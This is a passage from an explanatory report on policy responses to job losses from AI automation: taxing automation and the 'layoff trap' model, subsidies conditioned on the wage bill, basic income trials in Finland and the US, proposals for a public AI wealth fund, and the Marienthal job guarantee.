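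But if the clerk quickly finds another job at the same pay, the government keeps the tax on her wages and gains $2,300 from the software, while the employer still saves $4,000. So the tax gap does the most harm when displaced workers stay out of work.

Acemoglu and colleagues' main remedy is to tax labour less and capital more, which doesn't require a tax on robots. In their model, cutting the tax on labour to about 18% and raising the tax on capital to about 27% would increase employment by around 4%. The estimate depends on how readily people work more when their take-home pay rises.

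South Korea took a small step in this direction in 2017 by reducing a tax credit for investment in productivity-raising equipment, including automation. Newspapers called the change the world's first robot tax. Firms had been able to claim 3% to 7% of what they spent, and the government cut that rate by up to two percentage points for larger firms, or up to $2,000 on a $100,000 machine. It temporarily raised the credit again in 2019 to encourage investment.

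Such a small change probably had little effect, and there is no good evidence that it had a large one. According to the International Federation of Robotics, South Korea had 710 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2017 and 1,012 in 2023. The number might have risen even faster with the full credit, so these figures don't show whether the cut slowed automation, but they do show that a cut of this size is far from enough to stop it.

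### The layoff trap

A different argument for taxing automation applies even if the tax system treats people and machines alike. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, start from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but when that worker spends less, most of the lost sales fall on other firms. The demand lost for each automated job is

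λ(1 − η)w

where

- w is the worker's wage
- λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products
- η is the share of the lost wage that workers recover through new jobs, benefits or other sources

For example, if a worker loses a $50,000 job to automation and recovers 60% of the wage (η = 0.6), their income falls by $20,000. They would have spent half of that on the industry's products (λ = 0.5), so the industry loses $10,000 in sales. If the industry has ten identical firms, the one that automated the job loses $1,000 and its nine competitors together lose the other $9,000.

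Suppose each firm has 100 jobs and AI can do any of them for $29,000, saving $21,000 per job. Setting up the AI costs almost nothing for the easiest job to automate and $500 more for each job after that, so it costs $20,000 for the 40th. A firm deciding alone subtracts the $1,000 in sales it would lose itself from automating each job, which leaves a saving of $20,000, so it stops at 40 jobs. If the ten firms decided together, they would subtract the full $10,000 in lost sales, and each would stop at 22.

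| Each firm, compared with no automation | Firms decide alone | Firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs automated | 40 | 22 |
| Saved on wages, after paying for AI | $840,000 | $462,000 |
| Set-up costs | $400,000 | $121,000 |
| Lost sales | $400,000 | $220,000 |
| Gain in profit | $40,000 | $121,000 |

Every firm would earn more if they all stopped at 22, but none has a reason to stop there alone. Its competitors' layoffs would still reduce its sales, and it would give up the savings from further layoffs of its own. A promise to hold back wouldn't last, because each firm would gain by breaking it. More competition makes the problem worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the sales lost to its own layoffs. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it would stop at 22.

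The model's remedy is a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that other firms lose, which is $9,000 here. A firm deciding alone would then stop after automating 22 jobs. It would also owe $198,000 in tax and, unless the government returned some of the money, would be worse off than if it had automated nothing. Employers might therefore oppose the tax, even though the model predicts that they could all gain from it.

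A tax on profits wouldn't work in the same way, because a firm that pays a fifth of its profits in tax still earns the most by automating the same number of jobs. But profit taxes can pay for help. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would put money from what one supporter calls a "Big Tech tax" into an AI Horizon Fund for workers and their communities. Whether the tax also slowed automation would depend on what the government taxed.

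If retraining helped displaced workers recover 80% of their old wages instead of 60%, the lost sales would halve to $5,000 a job and the tax would fall to $4,500. If it moved them into better-paid jobs, their spending would rise, firms would automate too slowly, and the model would imply a subsidy for automation instead of a tax.

### What the model leaves out

The basic model assumes that business owners spend none of their extra profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and find that the problem shrinks as owners spend more. With the numbers above, it would disappear if owners spent about 48% of the savings this way. Owners are unlikely to spend that much in one industry, but the money they spend or invest elsewhere creates demand there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that layoffs elsewhere also reduce spending on this industry's products,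 so they think a single-industry model understates the problem. The model also leaves out central banks, which can cut interest rates if spending is too low across the whole economy.

The model's treatment of prices is a more serious weakness. In the basic model, firms produce as much after automating as before, so when customers have less to spend, prices fall until everything sells. People who still have jobs can then buy more with the same pay. The model counts the firms' lower revenue as a loss but doesn't count the customers' gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this when they discuss more productive AI, but it applies to the basic case too. Their claim that automation leaves both workers and owners worse off is about dollar incomes, not what those incomes can buy.

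They also say that layoffs are not yet large enough for the effect to be easy to detect. If the model is right, profits should fall in industries where many competing firms lay people off at once. Customer support would be a good place to look. The model describes a danger that governments should watch for, but it is too early to base a $9,000 tax on it.

### Defining an automated job

A tax on automation also needs a workable definition of an automated job. Tax officials would find it as hard as benefit officials to prove that AI had replaced someone, and a start-up that has used AI from its first day has no replaced workers to count. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax authorities could use payroll records, purchasing records and audits, and argue that even a rough tax would help. But no employer in New York ticked the box attributing layoffs to automation, even though doing so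 cost nothing. With $9,000 at stake for each job, companies would have a much stronger reason to call a layoff a reorganisation.

Governments can change the general taxes on labour and equipment without knowing why a firm bought a computer or dismissed a clerk. But a higher tax on equipment also raises the cost of ambulances and cranes, which may make workers more productive without replacing them.

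### Moving abroad and lost output

If one country taxes automation, an insurer there could have its claims processed by AI in another country, and the first country would lose both the jobs and the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international agreements or a charge at the border, like those some governments apply to carbon-intensive imports. This charge would be much harder to calculate than one on steel, because officials would have to work out how many jobs AI had replaced in producing an import such as a legal opinion. Cutting taxes on wages is less likely to push work abroad, since it makes employing people at home cheaper.

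Taxing automation could also make a country poorer. In the layoff-trap example, stopping at 22 jobs means each firm gives up $99,000 in savings after set-up costs. If lost spending would have recovered anyway, society gives up those savings without gaining anything in return.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, favor letting AI adoption proceed and sharing the gains. In their model, AI lowers the wages of the people it can replace, such as translators and routine programmers, and raises the wages of the engineers who build it. Taxing the engineers can fund compensation for the people whose wages fall, without reducing output.

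That conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that people work the same amount however much the government taxes them, so a tax on wages can't reduce employment, which is the harm that worries Acemoglu and colleagues. The second is that replaced workers move straight to other tasks at lower pay, so nobody becomes unemployed. The case for slowing automation is strongest when workers can't move that quickly. In Levy Yeyati's model of the queue for retraining, faster automation pushes more people out of work permanently. A temporary tax could give workers time, if the government could introduce it before most of the layoffs.

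### Paying for AI that helps workers

Governments could instead subsidise AI that assists people. This avoids penalising firms for adopting a useful technology and gives them less reason to move abroad. In the American payroll data, young people have fared better in jobs where AI mostly assists them.

The employer decides how to use the time AI saves, so an official approving a grant can't tell from the software alone whether it will lead to job cuts. If software drafts medical notes, for example, a hospital could have its nurses spend more time with patients, or it could employ fewer nurses.

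Tying the condition to what the employer does after receiving the subsidy makes more sense. A hospital might receive $500,000 and have to repay part of it if its total wage bill fell by more than 5% within three years. Officials could check this from payroll records, and the rule would be much firmer than the "clear expectations" Singapore plans to set for firms that receive AI grants. Using the wage bill instead of the number of employees would also discourage firms from replacing well-paid staff with lower-paid ones.

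A rule like this would sometimes penalize or reward the wrong firms. A firm that lost its biggest customer would have to repay money when it could least afford to, while one that was going to expand anyway would keep the grant. The government could reduce both errors by comparing each firm with others in its industry. It would also have to count contractors, or a firm could take its savings from AI by cutting employees and hiring the same people back as contractors on worse terms.

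## Basic income, public ownership and guaranteed jobs

Retraining, wage insurance and conditions on subsidies are all designed for an economy in which most displaced workers eventually find other jobs. If AI reduced the demand for human work across the economy, there could be too few jobs to retrain for. People would then need an income that didn't come from a job, or jobs that the government created.

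### When there would be too little work

Earlier machines destroyed jobs, but lower prices left customers with money to spend on other things, which created new jobs. The same will happen with AI only if people can still do enough things that machines can't do as cheaply.

In a simple model from *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), the share of income that goes to workers shrinks towards zero only if AI can do every essential task. If AI can do only some of them, workers move to the tasks that still need people. Human work is then scarce, so it stays well paid, and inequality may rise for a while but then falls back.

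Building a house, for example, takes a design and a construction crew. If AI makes designs almost free, more people can afford to build, and an architect who loses her job could retrain as a builder. If robots can also do the building for $5 an hour, no employer has to pay a builder more than that. There might still be jobs, but nobody could live on the wages. Growiec and colleagues therefore leave open whether the result would be mass unemployment or very low wages.

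For this to happen, AI and robots would have to do nearly all essential work for less than a living wage. Computers and robots would also have to be plentiful, because otherwise firms would keep them for the most valuable tasks and hire people for the rest. And customers would have to accept machines in jobs such as nursing and teaching, where many may prefer a person.

Jackson and Kanik are more optimistic because their model assumes that replaced workers always find other work. To keep those workers at their old standard of living, the government would have to tax AI engineers at a rate that rises at first but later falls, because the economy grows while the cost of the old standard stays the same. For replaced workers to share equally in the gains, the rate would have to keep rising.

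American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so a general shortage of work is still hypothetical. But AI is improving fast enough that governments have good reason to study how they would respond to one.

### Two basic income trials

A basic income is a regular payment that people receive whether or not they work. In 2017 Finland began paying one to 2,000 randomly chosen people who had been receiving the minimum unemployment benefit. They got €560 a month for two years, about the same as their benefit after tax, but they no longer had to look for work to receive it, and they kept it if they found a job.

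This greatly increased the financial gain from working. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021) calculate in *Removing Welfare Traps* that an average person who took a job at €2,000 a month would normally lose 65.5% of the pay to taxes and lower benefits, leaving them €690 a month better off. With the basic income, they would lose 42.5% and be €1,150 a month better off.

Even so, recipients worked only 1.5 days more in the first year than the control group, which averaged 49 days, and the difference could be due to chance. In the second year they worked 6.6 days more, but by then Finland had tightened the rules for unemployment benefits. The new rules affected the two groups differently, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the basic income.

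*Results of the basic income experiment* (2020), from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, found that recipients reported more satisfaction with their lives and less mental strain than the control group. That evidence is weak because 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered the survey, according to VATT's *Preliminary results of the basic income experiment*. If contented recipients were more likely to reply, the survey would exaggerate the benefit.

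An American trial gave people extra money instead of replacing a benefit. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study* says the project began because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, believed AI might make some form of basic income necessary. Two non-profits in Texas and Illinois paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes. Their household income had averaged about $29,900 a year before the trial, so the $1,000 payments raised it by around 40%.

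*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their labour market participation rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. The household's other income fell by 28 cents for every dollar it received, so a household that received $12,000 a year was about $8,600 better off before tax.

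Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. When they were out of work, they stayed out about 0.8 months longer, but they didn't end up in better jobs. They also weren't significantly more likely to complete a degree, although the estimates were larger for younger people. These results give little reason to expect that cash alone would lead displaced workers to retrain. Recipients' wellbeing improved in the first year but then returned to the control group's level.

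The payments changed most people's behaviour little in both trials. The American recipients worked somewhat less, which reduces economic output when employers need workers. If jobs were scarce, working less might do little harm, because someone else could take those hours.

Neither trial can show what would happen if jobs disappeared. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that 58% of the American recipients had a job when they enrolled, during the pandemic, and 72% had one at the end. The share in the control group rose from 59% to 74%. Recipients were choosing how much to work while employers were hiring again, and they knew the payments would stop after three years, so giving up a good job would have been risky. The trials were also too small to affect local wages or prices.

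A more informative experiment would pay everyone in a town that had just lost its main employer. Even then, people could move to places that still had jobs, which they couldn't do if AI had reduced demand for workers everywhere.

### The cost of $1,000 a month

The United States has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, nearly half of the roughly $7 trillion that the federal government spends annually. The net cost would be lower because the government could recover some of the money through taxes. If it raised a well-paid lawyer's taxes by $12,000, for instance, the increase would cancel out her payment. It could also save money by cutting other benefits, though some poor families might then end up with less.

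The payment would still replace only a fifth of a $60,000 salary. If AI had displaced five million people, the same $3.24 trillion would come to $648,000 for each of them. As long as displaced workers are a small minority, temporary insurance can give them far more help at a much lower total cost. A universal payment makes more sense if job loss becomes so common that most people need support.

An equal payment to everyone doesn't change the gap in dollars between rich and poor, so its effect on inequality depends largely on who pays for it. Income tax would be a poor way to fund it, because it would raise less as wages fell. A tax on the use of AI models, often called a token tax, might help at first. But Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to become so plentiful that most income goes to the owners of the computers and robots that run it. They favour taxing that capital, although its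 owners may move it abroad unless countries cooperate.

Taxes on land and consumption avoid some of these problems. Nobody can move land to another country, but natural resources earn less than 5% of national income, which limits how much a land tax could raise. A consumption tax at a constant rate does little to discourage investment, but it would become less useful if AI systems used a large share of output for something other than human consumption, such as building more computers.

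The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested that governments cap the production of robots and AI computing power, auction permits to build them and share the revenue among citizens. Companies would find this harder to avoid than a tax on profits, because they would have to pay before they built anything.

Governments would also have to decide how the payment should grow. If average incomes rose by 5% a year, a fixed payment would fall by more than 60% relative to those incomes over 20 years. Linking the payment to income from capital would prevent that, but company owners would have a strong reason to lobby against this.

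### Owning a share instead

Public ownership would give citizens a direct claim on profits. A national fund could hold shares in companies and pay everyone a dividend, or the government could give each person their own stake, which economists call universal basic capital. The payments would rise automatically if profits rose.

Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to sell these stakes. A laid-off clerk with $20,000 in shares might sell them to pay the rent, and if enough people did the same, ownership would soon be as unequal as before. A ban on sales would protect her future income but stop her from using the money when she most needed it.

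Alaska has a fund of this kind. It invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid residents, including children, a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend was $1,606 in 2019, or $6,424 for a family of four. In a 2022 study, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found no effect on overall employment, though more people worked part-time. They suggest that residents' spending at local businesses created jobs, offsetting any drop in the number of people who wanted to work.

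Alaska pays a dividend to nearly everyone in the state and has no plan to stop, so researchers can study the effects of a universal, open-ended payment, which the trials couldn't test. But the dividend is much too small to live on ($1,000 in 2025), and politicians have repeatedly cut it to pay for other things.

### Proposals for an AI fund

OpenAI called for a public wealth fund in April 2026. It later offered the US government between 1% and 5% of its shares to start one, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. In June, Chen (2026) reported in *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* that senior officials were considering stakes in several AI companies. President Trump said he liked the idea of making the public partners in the companies and predicted that it would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would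 make 'em rich'*).

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a far bigger stake, 50%, in the leading AI companies. That would give it a $7 trillion portfolio, according to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026). In South Korea, a senior presidential official suggested paying a "citizen dividend" from unusually high AI profits, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported (鲍, *美国版“AI全民红利”*).

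How much people would receive depends heavily on the size of the stake. A fund can pay out about 4% of its value each year and still last. The table shows what that would mean for 270 million American adults. The first row assumes that OpenAI is worth $1 trillion.

| Fund | Value | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $50 billion | $7 |
| Sanders's proposal | $7 trillion | About $1,040 |
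| Fund large enough to pay $1,000 a month | $81 trillion | $12,000 |

If AI companies became ten times as valuable, Sanders's fund could pay each adult over $10,000 a year. The best argument for acquiring shares early is that the fund would pay the most if AI companies earned enormous profits and workers earned little. Buying the shares after their price had risen would cost far more.

But AI companies might also lose value. Cameron objects that they are very different from the industries that support the funds in Alaska and Norway, which began with cash from oil. A young technology company may pay no dividends for years, so an AI fund might have to sell shares to pay anyone. The fund could also own the wrong companies. If Growiec and colleagues are right that the profits will eventually go to the owners of computers and robots, a fund should hold chipmakers, data centres and robotics firms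 as well as AI developers.

A government that owned half of an AI company would also profit from weak regulation of it. Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies want a public shareholder partly as insurance against regulation. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has warned that public ownership could lead to government surveillance of citizens. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) think critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes, as they write in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*. A fund with no voting rights could reduce the risk of political control, but its income would still depend on the companies' profits.

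Countries without large AI companies have a harder problem, because much of the profit will go to foreign owners. They could buy foreign shares at the market price. Another proposal would require large companies to contribute shares in proportion to their sales in each country, so a company could not avoid the charge by moving its headquarters.

### What people lose besides pay

A dividend replaces lost income but not the other things people get from their jobs. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, found that losing a job involuntarily harms life satisfaction and mental health by more than the loss of income can explain. The harm grows the longer people are unemployed. Most lottery winners keep working, even after large wins, which also suggests that they value more than the pay.

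Retired people are generally content if they chose to stop working. When unemployed people reach retirement age, their wellbeing can rise even if their income and daily routine stay the same, presumably because nobody expects them to have a job any more. If so, being out of work might hurt less in a society where most people had stopped working. It would hurt most during an uneven transition, when many of a displaced worker's neighbours still had jobs.

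Volunteering and other activities can replace some of what a job provides. Governments can also provide jobs directly. In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and such jobs can keep wellbeing high. But they also lead people to turn down ordinary jobs that pay less, and make them dependent on the state.

### The Marienthal job guarantee

In October 2020 Austria's employment service began offering a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, a small town near Vienna. The town includes Marienthal, where sociologists had documented the despair that followed a factory closure in the 1930s. Participation was voluntary, and people who declined could keep their benefits. After about eight weeks of preparation, some participants took subsidised jobs with ordinary firms. Most joined a social enterprise, where they did work such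 as restoring furniture and looking after public gardens, and earned at least the minimum wage set by collective agreement.

In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2022) divided the first 62 participants into matched pairs and randomly chose one person in each pair to start four months before the other. Those who started first soon had higher incomes and more financial security than those still waiting. They also had more structure to their days, more social contact and a stronger sense of shared purpose. Their physical health didn't change, and the economists hadn't expected it to in so short a time.

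The economists could use the lottery to measure effects only in the first few months, because everyone eventually got an offer. For longer-term effects, they compared participants with similar people in other towns. Over three and a half years, participants worked an average of 771 days, compared with 216 in the comparison group. The programme almost eliminated long-term unemployment in the town, and there was no sign that it had taken jobs from other residents. But more than 90% of the extra days were in subsidised jobs, and participants worked only 29 more days than the comparison group in unsubsidised ones.

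The final version of the study, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), puts the cost at €237 per participant per month, while participants' incomes rose by €102. Both figures allow for the unemployment benefits that participants would otherwise have received. An earlier policy brief, Oxford Martin School's *Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing & Eliminates Long-Term Unemployment* (2025), had forecast that the scheme would cost slightly less than benefits. The actual extra cost looks modest if society puts much value on the improvement in participants' lives, and it fell sharply in the second half of the programme as people moved into ordinary jobs.

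A larger Austrian scheme did more to get people back into regular work. It offered long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over up to two years in a fully subsidised job. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* uses the age limit to estimate the scheme's effect, much as economists did for American wage insurance. Two years after the scheme ended, participation had raised people's chance of being in regular employment by 43 percentage points, mostly through jobs at new employers. That is far more than retraining usually achieves, although the estimate applies mainly to people close to 50.

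Neither programme tested a guarantee for laid-off professionals. About half of those eligible in Gramatneusiedl were over 50, and about half had left school at the minimum age. A former analyst might find a minimum-wage job restoring furniture humiliating, or might welcome the company. Ordinary employers were also still hiring, so participants could move to other jobs. In an economy without enough work, people might need a guaranteed job until they retire.

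### Shorter working hours

Governments could also spread the remaining work among more people. In the earlier example of an insurer, AI let each of 100 claims handlers do a quarter more work, so the firm needed only 80 of them. It could instead keep all 100 and cut their week from 40 hours to 32.

If weekly pay falls by a fifth to match the eight hours cut, the workers bear the cost. If pay stays the same, the firm saves nothing on wages and has little reason to buy the AI. The firm and its workers could split the gain, but a firm facing cheaper competitors might not be able to afford that.

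Between 1997 and 2000, Quebec lowered the standard working week from 44 hours to 40. Employers didn't have to raise hourly pay to make up for the lost hours, which should have made hiring easier. The economist Mikal Skuterud found that full-time employees worked fewer hours but employment didn't rise, even in the industries where hours fell most. Employers may have found ways to get the same work done in less time, or been unable to find new staff with the right skills.

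The result is evidence against shortening hours to create jobs. It is weaker evidence against shortening them to avoid layoffs when AI has already reduced the amount of work, because the firm then keeps people who know the job. Shorter hours may also be worthwhile if people prefer more free time to higher pay.

### What governments had adopted by December 2026

By early December 2026, no national government appeared to have adopted a basic income, a public wealth fund, a job guarantee or a shorter working week because of AI. Growiec and colleagues wrote in September that no country had a permanent universal basic income. The Marshall Islands may be an exception. In late 2025 it began paying resident citizens about $200 every three months, but the purpose was to help with living costs.

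The American plans for an AI fund were still proposals in October. The US government had agreed to take up to 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but the deal included no dividend for citizens. Republicans opposed Sanders's bill, and Singapore had promised only to consider structural changes. After the Marienthal pilot, Austria's finance minister announced €50 million in response to ordinary long-term unemployment. At the pilot's budgeted cost of about €30,000 a year per participant, the €50 million would pay for roughly 1,700 jobs for one year.

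Finland's experience suggests a government couldn't introduce a basic income quickly in a crisis. Finland announced its experiment in May 2015 and made the first payments in January 2017. The original plan included people who had jobs, but the government left them out because the tax authority said it couldn't change its systems in time.
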